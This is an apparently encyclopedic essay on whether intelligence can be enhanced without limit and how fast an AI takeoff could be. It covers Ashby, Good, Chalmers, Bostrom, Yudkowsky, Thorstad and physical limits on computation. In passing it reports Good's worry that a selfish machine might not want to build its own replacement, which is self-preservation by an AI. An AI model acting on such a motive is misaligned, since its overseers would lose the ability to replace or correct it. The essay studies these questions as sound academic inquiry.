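# Whether intelligence can be enhanced without limit, and what the answer means for the speed of AI takeoff

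## What intelligence enhancement and takeoff mean

Intelligence enhancement is any process that makes a person, a group or a machine better at solving problems. Schools do it for children, libraries and laboratories do it for whole societies, and engineers have been doing it for computers since the middle of the twentieth century. Researchers disagree about how far it can go and what that means for artificial intelligence (AI). If each AI system helps to build a better one, machines might go from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months, or progress might stall for decades. How high intelligence can rise is a separate question from how quickly it can get there.

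### What counts as intelligence

Intelligence has no standard definition. *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) gathered about seventy from dictionaries, psychologists and AI researchers. The psychologist Edwin Boring held that intelligence is whatever intelligence tests measure, while the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky called it "the ability to solve hard problems". Legg and Hutter's own definition is "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments", where an agent is anything that acts. The discussion continues in *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), which compares their formula with Pei Wang's definition of intelligence as a capacity to adapt with insufficient knowledge and resources.

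Intelligence here means the ability to solve problems across many domains. A program that beats every human at Go but can do nothing else is not very intelligent in this sense.

Even so, the choice of definition can change whether a particular system counts as an improvement. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, contrasts the usual practice of scoring AI on batches of tasks with François Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency in learning, so that capability should be divided by the data and computing power it took. A system that doubles its score using ten times the computing power has improved by the first definition but got worse by the second. Ord also notes that chess programs have gained Elo points (the standard chess rating) at a roughly steady rate, but because Elo is logarithmic, their odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially over the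 same years. A claim that intelligence is growing exponentially, or without bound, should therefore specify the scale.

### Ashby's amplifier

The British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby turned intelligence enhancement into an engineering problem. *Design for an Intelligence Amplifier* (Ashby, 1956) begins with a chart of adult IQ scores, on which very few people stand above 150 and nobody above 200. Ashby argued that looking for a genius was therefore a poor way to solve problems that were too hard for everyone, just as breeding stronger slaves would have been a poor way for Roman engineers to get more power. The steam engine later multiplied physical strength. A workman of the 1950s commanded about a thousand horsepower while his muscles supplied a tenth of one, and Ashby wrote that an amplifier with the same ratio would give a brain-worker "an I.Q of a million". That figure is rhetorical, since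 an IQ score only places a person within a population, but the ratio of ten thousand to one fairly conveys the ambition.

Ashby's argument treats solving a problem as selecting the right item from a set of possibilities. Candidate answers are easy to produce. A child doodling symbols will eventually write cos²x + sin²x = 1. By Ashby's reckoning, the colliding molecules in a cubic centimetre of air produce it more than a hundred thousand times a second, if we read their left and right turns as a code. But the child and the air produce false variants just as readily. Someone who learns mathematics writes fewer formulas than before because they have become selective.

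Ashby argued that a machine can outdo its designer at selection, against the objection that it can select only what it was built to select. He gave the example of a stoker who keeps a factory running by shovelling coal. Energy is conserved at every stage, yet the stoker's small effort releases the much larger energy in the coal. Selection can also work in two stages. Suppose someone who needs a plumber knows only Brown and Green, and chooses Green. That is a choice between two, or one bit. A secretary who then looks up Green's number selects the same plumber from a directory of 50,000, which is 15.6 bits.

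An intelligence amplifier is a machine that makes the second, larger selection. Ashby's design couples the system that has the problem, such as an economy, to a device that keeps feeding in random changes and can come to rest only when a stated condition holds. His working example, the homeostat, tried random combinations of settings, from about 300,000 possible ones, until its four needles settled at the centre. Ashby had not worked out in advance which combinations would work.

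The principle leaves out how long the search takes, and a useful amplifier has to select quickly as well as correctly. The trigonometric formula has thirteen symbols, and if each could be any of fifty signs, there are about 2⁷³ possible strings. Checking them at a billion a second would take some 300,000 years. Ashby knew of this difficulty and discussed ways round it. It also explains why Douglas Lenat and Edward Feigenbaum, in a definition from Legg and Hutter's collection, defined intelligence as the power to find an adequate solution "rapidly" in an immense search space.

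The signal that the economy has met the condition (Ashby's examples include fewer than 100,000 unemployed) comes from the economy, and the device cannot produce it. Such a signal is outside information, meaning data, test results, experiments or human judgement that an improving system did not generate itself.

### Three routes

Enhancement can work on individual people, groups of people, or machines. *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), by the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge, lists four ways greater-than-human intelligence might arrive: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, very close links between a person and a computer, and biological improvement of the brain. The first enhances machines, the second enhances groups, and the last two enhance individuals. Shared databases and better rules for meetings can also enhance groups. The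 computer pioneer Douglas Engelbart pursued group enhancement in the 1960s.

Vinge thought that enhancing human intelligence was very likely easier than building machine intelligence, because in humans "the hardest development problems have already been solved". That was reasonable in 1993, but machines have progressed faster. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin et al., 2026) mentions AI runs that constructed a proof about the equations of fluid flow and others that translated a 500,000-line program from one programming language to another in under two weeks. It also explains why enhancing machines is different. Engineers can copy a program exactly, including everything it has learned, whereas every child has to learn algebra afresh. They can also run the program faster on faster hardware, or run a million copies and pool what the copies learn. All of these advantages grow as computers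 improve.

In practice, the routes mix. A mathematician working with an AI assistant is an enhanced individual, and an AI company is a group of people who use powerful tools to build better AI.

### Good's addition

Ashby's amplifier improves the answers people get, but it does not build amplifiers. According to the cybernetician Klaus Krippendorff, the intelligence it amplifies comes from the designer, who chooses the criterion and builds the machine.

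The statistician I. J. Good removed that restriction in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), which defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so "an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines", and Good wrote that the result would be an "intelligence explosion" that left human intelligence far behind. The new element was that each gain improves the ability that produces the next one, whereas stronger steam engines don't make their designers any cleverer. David Chalmers later recast the argument as a set of explicit premises.

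Good had been considering the idea for some years. Good (1962) worried that a selfish machine might not want to design its own replacement, and suggested letting it improve itself instead, for example by growing larger. He guessed 1978 as the date. In 1965 he wrote only that an ultraintelligent machine was more likely than not within the twentieth century. Both forecasts were wrong, but this does not affect his argument, because no step in it depends on a date.

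The loop is now called recursive self-improvement. AI contributes to the research that produces better AI, which then contributes more. Ord uses the term broadly, to include cases where humans still do nearly all the work and cases where the gains soon fizzle out. In this sense, the loop can start well before any machine surpasses every human, and it need not lead to an intelligence explosion, the special case in which recursive self-improvement makes AI progress accelerate sharply.

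### Ceilings, takeoff and two kinds of singularity

Improvement is open-ended if a higher level follows every level a system reaches. Growth is unbounded if it eventually passes every finite level on a stated scale. Improvement can be open-ended without being unbounded on a given scale, as a variation on an example of Ord's shows. Suppose a program gets 90 percent of its tasks right, then 99 percent, then 99.9, and so on, with a tenth as many errors at each step. Its improvement is open-ended, but its percentage correct can never pass 100. Its growth is unbounded if we measure the average number of tasks between errors instead, which rises from ten to a hundred to a thousand and eventually passes every finite number.

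A ceiling is a level that a given process of improvement cannot pass. A different process may have a higher ceiling or none. The empty right-hand side of Ashby's IQ chart suggests a ceiling on how intelligent ordinary birth and schooling can make one person, but it provides little evidence about the limits of groups and none about the limits of machines.

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to AI far beyond it. Genewein and colleagues define the lower end as artificial general intelligence (AGI), which matches the median person on most cognitive tasks. They define the upper end as artificial superintelligence (ASI), which at a minimum reliably outperforms tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on a single problem, and does so perhaps ten times faster. They limit the experts to 2010 technology, partly so that the experts cannot win by building a superintelligence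 first. The lower end is less distinct than it looks, because AI already exceeds people at many tasks and the first AGI will be superhuman at many of them.

A takeoff is fast if it takes about a year or less and slow if it takes many years; durations in between are a grey area. Older writing uses "hard" and "soft" takeoff for much the same contrast. The entry on intelligence explosions at LessWrong, a forum where much of this debate took place, distinguishes them only by how quickly the AI reaches its physical limits. "Fast" therefore describes only the speed of the takeoff, not how intelligent the AI eventually becomes. An AI could pass human level in a few months and then stop not far above it.

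"Singularity" has two meanings. Vinge's is about prediction. In a January 1983 magazine column, quoted in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's *Singularity* entry, he compared the creation of intelligences greater than our own to the centre of a black hole, a transition nobody can see through. This was partly a professional problem, since science-fiction writers could no longer extrapolate honestly to an interstellar future. Ten years later, Vinge described the singularity as the point at which existing models of the world must be discarded, and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. Good had earlier hinted at the same limit on prediction when he declined to guess what principles ultraintelligent designers would use.

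In mathematics, a quantity has a singularity in time if it goes to infinity at a finite date. Suppose computing speed doubles in two years, then in one year, then in six months, and so on. These times add up to four years, so speed would double infinitely many times by then. Ord calls this singular growth, a useful label because it leaves "singularity" free for Vinge's meaning. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real infinity. The usual view is that such a model may fit for a while but must fail before the date of the singularity. Genewein and colleagues observe that people now say "the Singularity" for any rapid takeoff, including those whose growth has no mathematical singularity.

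Neither meaning implies the other. Exponential growth never reaches infinity, yet it could carry AI well past the point where people can foresee what it will do. And if the program that kept cutting its errors eventually made none, its average number of tasks between errors would become infinite on a definite date, but the future would be no harder to predict.

### Three questions

The dispute comes down to three questions. One is whether some limit stops every process of improvement or only particular ones. Vinge raised a version of this question by asking whether a dog's mind, run at enormous speed for a thousand years, would ever arrive at a human insight. If not, speed alone is the wrong kind of improvement, and the same doubt applies to running more copies.

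Another question is whether enhancement needs many cooperating minds. Good's argument is about a single machine that outdoes everyone. Genewein and colleagues allow that one superintelligence may consist of millions of instances working in parallel. They compare superintelligence with large groups of experts so that they don't have to separate individuals from collectives.

The speed of the process depends on how much each turn of the improvement loop adds and on the generation time, which is the time between one system and the successor it helps to build.

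Whether a system's ability has a limit doesn't determine how fast it grows. Suppose a system gains 1 unit of ability in its first turn, 1/2 in its second, 1/3 in its third and 1/n in its nth, and each turn takes a year. Ord cites this pattern of gains as one that has no bound. The gains 1/3 and 1/4 add up to more than 1/2, as do the next four gains, the next eight, and so on, so the system eventually passes any level. But it takes 11 years to pass 3 units, 83 years to pass 5, and 12,367 years to pass 10. Conversely, a process that closes nine-tenths of the remaining distance to its ceiling each month covers 99.9 percent of the way in three months, and that ceiling may be barely above the starting point.

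## The argument that each improved system can build a better one

I. J. Good thought an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow once a machine could outdo every human at design. In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) laid out the argument as numbered premises, so that anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is false.

Chalmers distinguishes three levels of machine intelligence. "AI" is at least as intelligent as an average human. "AI+" is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. "AI++", or superintelligence, is as far above the most intelligent human as that human is above a mouse.

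1. There will be AI before long.
2. If there is AI, there will be AI+ soon after.
3. If there is AI+, there will be AI++ soon after.
4. So there will be AI++ before too long.

Every line of the argument includes the qualification "absent defeaters". A defeater is anything that keeps people or machines from using their ability to build intelligent systems, such as a nuclear war or a ban. "Before long" means within centuries, and "soon after" means within decades. Chalmers measures intelligence purely by behaviour, so the argument does not depend on whether machines are conscious.

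He gives two reasons for expecting AI at all. First, the brain appears to be a machine, and engineers should eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. Second, evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so designers with foresight should be able to do it much faster. Critics often accept this step of the argument and dispute the later ones.

### Extendible methods

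The step from AI to AI+ depends on how people build the first AI. Chalmers calls a method extendible if its users can easily improve it to produce more intelligent systems. He says ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but isn't extendible, because doing it better doesn't produce more intelligent children. Brain emulation, the detailed simulation of a particular brain, isn't extendible either, because past a certain point a more faithful copy is no more intelligent.

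Machine learning, by contrast, looks extendible. Someone who has trained a system to human level can improve the learning algorithm or train for longer, and there is no obvious reason for the gains to stop at that level. Even a method that isn't extendible might lead to one that is, since emulated brains on fast hardware could do the research. An opponent of this step has to hold that human intelligence is at or near a maximum, or that the human ability to create intelligence happens to run out at the human level. Chalmers finds both unlikely, and although neither is contradictory, either would be quite a coincidence.

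### Proportionate gains

The step from AI+ to AI++ requires Good's loop to work many times. Chalmers bases this step on the proportionality thesis, the claim that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems.

If G(x) is the intelligence of a system x, and G′(x) is the intelligence of the best system x could build, the thesis is that G′(a)/G′(b) is at least G(a)/G(b) whenever a is more intelligent than b. Suppose people build a machine 10 percent more intelligent than themselves. By the thesis, the best successor this machine can build is at least 10 percent more intelligent than the best system people could have built, which is at least as intelligent as the machine itself. So the successor is at least 10 percent more intelligent than the machine, and the same reasoning applies to each later generation. If superintelligence means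 100 times human intelligence, 49 such steps are enough to reach it. The thesis therefore only has to hold for one type of system, over a limited number of generations.

Good's own remark, that a better designer can design better machines, is weaker than this, and the difference determines whether intelligence can grow without limit. Chalmers describes a case in which intelligence rises by 10 percent in one generation, 5 percent in the next, then 2.5 percent, and so on. Starting from 100, it rises to 110, 115.5, 118.4 and 119.9. Every machine is more intelligent than its maker, but none ever exceeds about 121.4.

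A simple rule produces almost the same pattern. Suppose human intelligence is 1, and the best system a designer can build has an intelligence of 1.1 times the square root of the designer's. Under this rule, a more intelligent designer can always build a better system. But the gains shrink with each generation, from 10 percent to 4.9 percent to 2.4 percent, and intelligence approaches a limit of 1.21, where a designer can only build a system as intelligent as itself.

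Intelligence can also grow without limit when proportionality fails. If the nth generation's gain is 10/n percent, intelligence eventually passes every level, but the first doubling takes about 620 generations.

The argument depends on how intelligence is measured. Chalmers concedes that if it succeeds on one measure, it will almost certainly fail on some rescaled version, perhaps a logarithmic one. He therefore admits only measures that fit ordinary judgements of intelligence reasonably well. This excludes some measures but leaves plenty of room for disagreement about whether one machine is 10 percent more intelligent than another.

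### Obstacles on Chalmers's own list

Chalmers sorts the ways the argument could fail into structural, correlation and manifestation obstacles. Correlation obstacles arise if the ability that amplifies itself is narrow. Programming ability might grow rapidly, for instance, without much improvement in solving scientific or social problems. Chalmers suspects that enough abilities improve together for the explosion to matter, but treats the extent of the correlation as an open question.

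Manifestation obstacles are the defeaters, which may be situational or motivational. Situational defeaters include disasters and shortages of energy or money. Motivational defeaters include people choosing not to build AI+, governments preventing it, and AI+ systems concluding that successors are not in their interest, which was Good's worry about a selfish machine. Chalmers thinks motivational defeaters are the most likely reason the explosion would not happen. A single AI+ strongly motivated to build successors might be enough to overcome them, unless other AI+ systems already existed and held it back.

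Structural obstacles would stop the loop even if everyone wanted it to continue. Intelligence might have an upper limit close to the human level, which is a question for the physics of computation. Humans might fall just short of the intelligence a species needs to build something smarter than itself. Or the gains might diminish, as in the halving series. Chalmers considers diminishing gains the most serious structural obstacle.

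He briefly answers the objection that each gain could be smaller than the last. He argues that a 10 percent gain in the relevant abilities would probably lead to all sorts of breakthroughs, and so to a next gain well above 10 percent. As evidence, he says that Alan Turing's design ability was not much greater than an average person's, yet Turing designed a computer while the average person designed nothing important.

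The philosopher David Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*, replies that this is one point on a curve, taken from the very beginning of computing, before anyone had used up the easy discoveries. It therefore can't show that the curve stays steep over many generations. He also objects that the example switches from intelligence to design ability. Many of Turing's contemporaries may have been more intelligent than Turing but unable to design a computer, and it isn't clear that Turing's machines could design anything. Both criticisms seem right. They remove Chalmers's evidence for the proportionality thesis but don't show that the thesis is false.

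### Bostrom's ratio

In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asked how fast intelligence would grow rather than whether each step would succeed. He set the rate of change in intelligence equal to optimisation power divided by recalcitrance, or dI/dt = O/R. Optimisation power is the effort going into improving the system, weighted by quality, and recalcitrance is the effort required for one more unit of intelligence.

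The information scientist Sebastian Benthall analysed two cases in *Don't Fear the Reaper* (2015). In both, the effort put into improving the system is αI + β, where I is the system's intelligence, αI is the system's own contribution and β is that of its human developers. If recalcitrance is constant, intelligence grows exponentially. If recalcitrance rises linearly with intelligence, it offsets the growing effort, and the growth in intelligence approaches a constant amount per year. A system can therefore put all of its ability into improving itself without its growth accelerating.

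Bostrom derived faster-than-exponential growth by supposing that recalcitrance falls as 1/I, where I is the system's intelligence. In the version that Thorstad reports, intelligence doubles in 7.5 months, grows a thousandfold in 17.9 and becomes infinite at 18. These figures follow from the equation dI/dt = kI(1 + I). In the parentheses, 1 is a steady contribution from people and I is the system's own contribution. The constant k is set so that people working alone would double the system's intelligence every 18 months.

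Bostrom based the assumption on the history of computing, in which capacity had been doubling about every 18 months. If the effort behind this was roughly constant, each additional unit of capacity must have taken proportionally less of it as capacity grew. Thorstad objects that the effort was not constant, since the research behind chips grew eighteen-fold between 1971 and 2014, and concludes that recalcitrance was rising.

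The conclusion depends on whether effort is measured per doubling or per unit of chip capacity. Over those 43 years, effort per doubling rose eighteen-fold, but a doubling every two years multiplied capacity by about three million. Effort per unit, which is what Bostrom means by recalcitrance, therefore fell by a factor of about 165,000. If the chips themselves had supplied the research effort, in proportion to their capacity, then under Bostrom's formula capacity would still have reached infinity at a finite date. Thorstad's case against Bostrom therefore depends mainly on a separate claim, that intelligence rises much more slowly than chip capacity.

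Bostrom's other reasons for expecting low recalcitrance are weaker. He suggests that a system could quickly absorb a large body of existing text, such as the Library of Congress, and that spare hardware might already be available to it. A participant in the online discussion *Superintelligence 6 intelligence explosion kinetics* pointed out that such gains happen only once and may already be used up, which leaves Bostrom's case dependent on an enormous increase in optimisation power.

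### Returns on cognitive reinvestment

In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) treats self-improvement as an investment problem. A mind can use its present ability to create larger, faster or better-designed minds, and the outcome depends on how much ability it gets back. Yudkowsky calls this the return on cognitive reinvestment and illustrates it with a nuclear pile, in which k is the average number of further neutrons that one neutron leads to. A disturbance in the pile dies away if k is below one and grows exponentially if k is above one.

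The halving series has a k of one half because each gain produces a gain half as large. The proportionality thesis amounts to the claim that k is at least one.

Yudkowsky sketches three cases. In the "fizzle", returns are logarithmic, so a million units of mental work yield about 13.8 units of improvement, and reinvesting those changes the result only in the fifth decimal place. In the "combustion", which he tentatively attributes to the economist Robin Hanson, k is slightly above one and AI speeds up the world economy gradually. In the "explosion", k is well above one and the AI can reinvest quickly, without waiting for new chip factories.

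Yudkowsky bases his argument for an intelligence explosion partly on the evolution of human ancestors. Natural selection improved their brains through small mutations, without foresight. If each improvement had been much harder to find than the last, progress should have slowed drastically between *Australopithecus* and modern humans, but brain size seems to have grown at a steady or slightly increasing rate. Other species should also have been catching up, since competitors tend to do so when returns diminish, but chimpanzees remain far behind humans.

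Population genetics gives the argument some support. A mutation that raises fitness by a fraction s has only about a 2s chance of spreading through a whole population of N individuals, and if it does spread, it takes about 2 ln(N)/s generations. A mutation with a 3 percent advantage would take about 875 generations to spread through a population of half a million. If the benefit of each new mutation had become very small, the mutations would have stopped spreading and brains would have stopped improving.

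Natural selection improved the brain from outside, whereas a self-improving AI would itself supply the pressure to improve. If ability rises linearly under constant pressure, it will grow exponentially when the pressure is proportional to ability. Yudkowsky expects any particular system either to get stuck early or to break through into rapid growth, with only a narrow zone in between.

Yudkowsky concedes several weak points. Selection on brains probably intensified over time, which could hide some decline in returns. Sexual selection may have rewarded small mental advantages out of proportion to their usefulness. Different things are also difficult for evolution and for engineers. Freely rotating wheels, for example, have hardly ever evolved. And people can only observe a planet on which intelligence evolved, so the early stages may have been far harder than they look. Yudkowsky thinks,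 however, that the last few million years are too short to hide such a hard step.

I think a larger gap would be hard to close with fossil evidence, because the fossil record stops at human-level intelligence.

The step from AI+ to AI++ happens entirely above human level. Yudkowsky argues that nothing known about intelligence suggests building a better system becomes sharply harder just past human ability. That is fair, but a sharp increase in difficulty ten generations later would also stop the process short of superintelligence.

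### Thorstad's objections and the replies

Thorstad argues against the strong claim that the intelligence of self-improving machines will grow at an accelerating rate until it is orders of magnitude above the human level. He gives five reasons to consider this improbable unless its defenders produce much better evidence, though he doesn't argue that it is physically impossible.

Thorstad first argues that the burden of proof lies with defenders of the singularity hypothesis, because sustained acceleration is rare and fast growth often levels off. World population rose from 1.6 billion in 1900 to 4 billion in 1975, and a well-known model from 1960 projected that it would become infinite in 2026. Forecasters now expect a peak of around 11 billion. In *Rebooting the singularity*, Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini and Tom Davidson (2025) respond by separating a weak version of the hypothesis from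 a strong one. They argue that the weak version has much better support and is nearly as worrying for AI safety. *What remains of the singularity hypothesis?* similarly concludes that the most extreme takeoffs are highly improbable, but that self-improvement could still change AI abilities enough within a short time to matter for safety. This reply concedes much of Thorstad's case, but it also means that refuting the strong version doesn't rule out a fast takeoff that ends after a modest number of generations.

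Thorstad's next reason is that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond that is never restocked, where the easy fish go first. He thinks using machines as researchers doesn't help, because the easy ideas run out no matter who is looking. But he defines research productivity as what a *fixed* amount of research yields, and in the loop that amount grows as better AI supplies more and better researchers. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) describes a threshold at which the gain that comes back through the loop offsets the productivity lost as further progress gets harder. Rapid progress is not by itself evidence that AI has crossed this threshold, since a large outside effort can also produce it. Falling productivity doesn't settle the question either, unless it is compared with the gain from the loop.

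Bottlenecks are a separate problem. If engineers can speed up nine-tenths of a process without limit but can't speed up the remaining tenth, the whole process runs at most ten times faster. Thorstad expects some parts of AI research, such as mining materials and building chip plants, to be hard to speed up. The arithmetic is sound, but a tenfold speed-up would still compress ten years of research into one, which is enough for a fast takeoff. The objection is stronger against growth that keeps accelerating, because that requires every slow part to speed up repeatedly.

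Thorstad also points to physical constraints. The transistors in the best circuits are only about ten times as wide as an atom, and packing in more of them makes chips harder to power and cool. Chalmers accepts that physics sets limits but sees little reason to think human brains are close to them. Yudkowsky adds that an AI would start with the improvements it could make quickly, above all better algorithms, which don't require smaller transistors.

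The last objection is that intelligence grows much more slowly than computing power. The best chips had 3,500 transistors in 1972 and 114 billion in 2022, yet few people would call computers 33 million times more intelligent. Thorstad cites research on chess, Go, protein folding, weather forecasting and oil exploration in which exponential increases in computing power brought only linear gains in performance. If that holds generally, exponential growth in intelligence would require computing power to grow faster than exponentially.

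Part of this evidence depends on the choice of scale, since Thorstad measures progress at chess and Go in Elo ratings, which are logarithmic. Kirk-Giannini replied differently to a reader who raised the same objection online. He wrote that doubling the computing power behind one answer may improve it only slightly, but a copied AI researcher works on other tasks in parallel. He imagined duplicating a talented engineer called Ava. The copies would bring no new ideas, but they could retrain, whereas a company hiring more people has to accept weaker and weaker candidates. The reader answered that a firm staffed entirely by Avas would be a "groupthink factory" with the same blind spots throughout.

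After this exchange, Thorstad's objection still stands for growth that comes only from giving one system more computing power. It is weaker against growth through copying, where the outcome depends on how much a thousand identical researchers can add to the work of one.

### Benthall on prediction

Benthall tries to show that recalcitrance is high for prediction, which he considers part of intelligence in every domain. His model predictor starts with a prior, meaning the probabilities it assigns to hypotheses before seeing any data, and updates them by Bayes's rule as data come in. He considers four ways it might improve. It can calculate the updates more accurately until they are exact, and faster until it reaches the limit of its hardware. It can't improve its prior intelligently without data, because the prior is by definition whatever it didn't learn from data. It can get better data,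 but only by interacting with the world.

Benthall concludes that a system rewriting its own algorithms will soon run out of improvements. The argument's weak point is that it holds hardware and data fixed. He acknowledges that both lie outside the system, that the recalcitrance of data is unknown, and that the argument isn't decisive. AI developers keep buying more chips and collecting more data, and a capable AI could help them do both.

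Even if recalcitrance becomes infinite at perfection when hardware and data are fixed, present systems could still be far from perfection. A program that approximates Bayes's rule very roughly may have much to gain before the limit matters. The fixed prior is also less of an obstacle for Good's loop than for a single predictor, since a designer can use everything it has learned to choose a better starting point for its successor.

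The survey *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (2026) similarly argues that the sceptical results it collects count against a system that improves with no external signal, but don't limit what AI can achieve when people direct the work.

### Why the premises fix no speed

Chalmers's argument depends most on the premise that AI+ will lead to AI++. Getting from AI to AI+ takes one successful extension of a method that has just worked, but getting from AI+ to AI++ takes dozens of successive gains, and the proportionality thesis, or something close to it, has to hold through enough of them. Chalmers called the thesis the key issue in 2012, in a passage that Yudkowsky quotes.

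Even if the thesis is true, how fast intelligence grows depends on how long each generation takes. If each generation is 10 percent better than the last, reaching 100 times human intelligence takes 49 generations. That is 98 years if a generation takes two years, but less than a year if it takes a week. Ord therefore treats generation time as central to how explosive growth can be.

Chalmers includes "soon after" in his premises, and in his later reply to 26 commentators he defines an intelligence explosion as a *rapid* increase to superintelligence. But the speed comes from an additional premise, that AI+ will run on hardware much faster than the human brain. Faster hardware shortens the thinking in each generation, but not necessarily the experiments.

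*AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) simulates agents that choose which hypotheses to test. An agent of intelligence β picks the best available hypothesis with probability β and otherwise picks at random. If a fraction r of the hypotheses are productive, its chance of success per test is β + (1 − β)r. When one hypothesis in ten is productive, an agent with β = 0.9 succeeds 4.8 times as often as one with β = 0.1, though it is nine times as intelligent by this measure. However rare productive hypotheses become, it can't succeed more than nine times as often.

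An agent that always chose perfectly needed 9.4 units of time to finish when each test took one unit, and 902 when each test took a hundred, though the two problems also differed somewhat in difficulty. Luuk assumes part of this result, because a more intelligent agent in the model can't design a faster test. Still, the simulation shows that a large advantage over human researchers is compatible with slow progress.

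Yudkowsky's nuclear pile has the same property. In the first man-made chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, k was 1.0006 and the number of neutrons doubled every two minutes. Growth was this slow because the reaction depended on the 0.6 percent of neutrons that emerge after a delay. If the immediate neutrons alone had produced the same k, the number would have doubled every tenth of a second.

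## Whether intelligence has an upper limit

One of the structural obstacles Chalmers lists is an upper limit on intelligence close to the human level, and he leaves that question to the physics of computation. Physics settles part of it, but any limit is a limit on a particular scale, and some of the scales in use have a maximum only because of how people constructed them.

### The choice of scale

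The same progress can look steady, exponential or like a plateau, depending on the scale used to measure it. If a chess program starts level with a fixed opponent and gains 50 Elo points a year, its rating rises steadily. Its odds of winning grow tenfold every eight years, because a lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one. Its expected share of the points in their games levels off, rising from 50 percent to 91 percent after eight years, 99 percent after sixteen and 99.9 percent after twenty-four.

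Ord calls two measures "similar" if unbounded growth in either one implies unbounded growth in the other. Elo and odds are similar because Elo rises with the logarithm of the odds, and the logarithm of a quantity that grows without limit also grows without limit, though it may take far longer to reach a given level. The share of points is not similar to either, since it can't pass 100 percent. Switching between Elo and odds therefore changes the shape of the curve but not whether it has a limit. Switching from either to a bounded measure, such as the share of points, imposes a limit.

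An infinite score can also mean fairly little. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, measures a system's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the system completes half the time. If a system has a 5 percent chance of ruining its work in each hour's worth of a task, its time horizon is 13.5 hours. Cutting that chance to 0.5 percent raises the horizon to 138 hours, and cutting it to zero makes the horizon infinite.

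As Ord points out, such a system would only be perfectly reliable at the kinds of computer work in METR's tests. It might still lack creativity or need far more examples than a person to learn something new, and another system might solve much harder problems with much less computing power. He compares this infinity to the one at the event horizon in Karl Schwarzschild's 1916 description of a black hole. Decades later, physicists showed that the infinity at the event horizon came from the choice of coordinates.

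### A score with a maximum by definition

*Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) turned its authors' verbal definition of intelligence, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is an agent and μ is any environment that a computer program can generate, such as a coin-guessing game or a simulated world. V is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment, and Legg and Hutter stipulate that it never exceeds 1. K is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit of complexity halves the environment's weight. The sum runs over all computable environments. An agent that acts at random scores low because it misses even the simplest patterns. IBM's chess computer Deep Blue also scores low, since chess is a single environment with a small weight.

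The weights add up to at most 1 and no reward exceeds 1, so no score can exceed 1. The highest score belongs to AIXI, an idealised agent that treats every computable environment as a hypothesis about the world. AIXI starts with the formula's weights as its probabilities, updates them by Bayes's rule as it observes, and always takes the action with the highest expected future reward. No computer can run it, because no program can calculate K for every environment. Genewein and colleagues note that programs can approximate AIXI ever more closely given more computing power, but the brute-force versions need very rapidly growing amounts of computing power for linear gains in intelligence. Programs can approach AIXI's score but never reach it, so for any given program there is a better one that still scores below AIXI.

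That bound is weak evidence about intelligence in the ordinary sense, because an average of scores capped at 1 can never exceed 1. Hutter (2012), in *Can Intelligence Explode?*, uses simple games to consider what such a bound would mean. In a world that contained only tic-tac-toe, nothing could be more intelligent than a player who used the optimal strategy, which is easy to learn. Chess also has an optimal strategy, but nobody can compute it in practice, so players can only get closer to it.

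Hutter then shows that changing the scale can make a bounded measure of intelligence infinite. Suppose perfect chess has an intelligence I of 1, and the best program at time t has an intelligence of t. If we measure intelligence as 1/(1 − I) instead, it goes to infinity at time 1, although the games look the same. Hutter finds the original scale more plausible, since a gain of 0.001 is a tiny improvement wherever it occurs. But he allows that a tiny lead could decide everything among nearly perfect competitors, as split seconds do in a race. He also doubts that humans are already close to the maximum, but can't rule it out.

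The ranking also depends on the reference machine, the computer that runs the programs, because the length of the shortest program for an environment varies from one machine to another. *Universal Intelligence* predicted that switching between simple reference machines would make little difference for highly intelligent agents. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that without some restriction on the machine, any computable routine, however stupid, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum. AIXI can score arbitrarily close to the minimum if it relies on a different machine from the one that sets the score. The proofs use machines that give a very high weight to a world in which an agent loses all reward forever once it departs from one particular routine.

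*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports the attempt to tie intelligence to good decisions but rejects the preference for simple environments altogether. Every version of the score has a maximum, but which agents come near it depends on weights that people have to choose.

### What physics allows

Physical limits don't depend on anyone's choice of weights, but they apply to computation rather than to intelligence. Under Landauer's principle, the best known of these limits, erasing one bit of information releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, where k is Boltzmann's constant and T is the temperature. At room temperature the minimum is 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules, so one joule can erase at most 3.5 × 10²⁰ bits.

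To compare this with real chips, we need to know how many bits one arithmetical operation erases. *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits?* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) estimates about ten for 8-bit numbers. Two numbers go in and one comes out, which loses eight bits, and the intermediate steps lose a few more. The minimum energy is then 2.9 × 10⁻²⁰ joules per operation. NVIDIA's specifications for a 100-megawatt data centre of its Vera Rubin machines list 7 × 10²⁰ such operations per second, or 1.4 × 10⁻¹³ joules each, which is about five million times the minimum. For 32-bit arithmetic, figures in *Thermodynamic Bound on Energy and Negentropy Costs of Inference* (2025) imply a ratio of about a hundred million.

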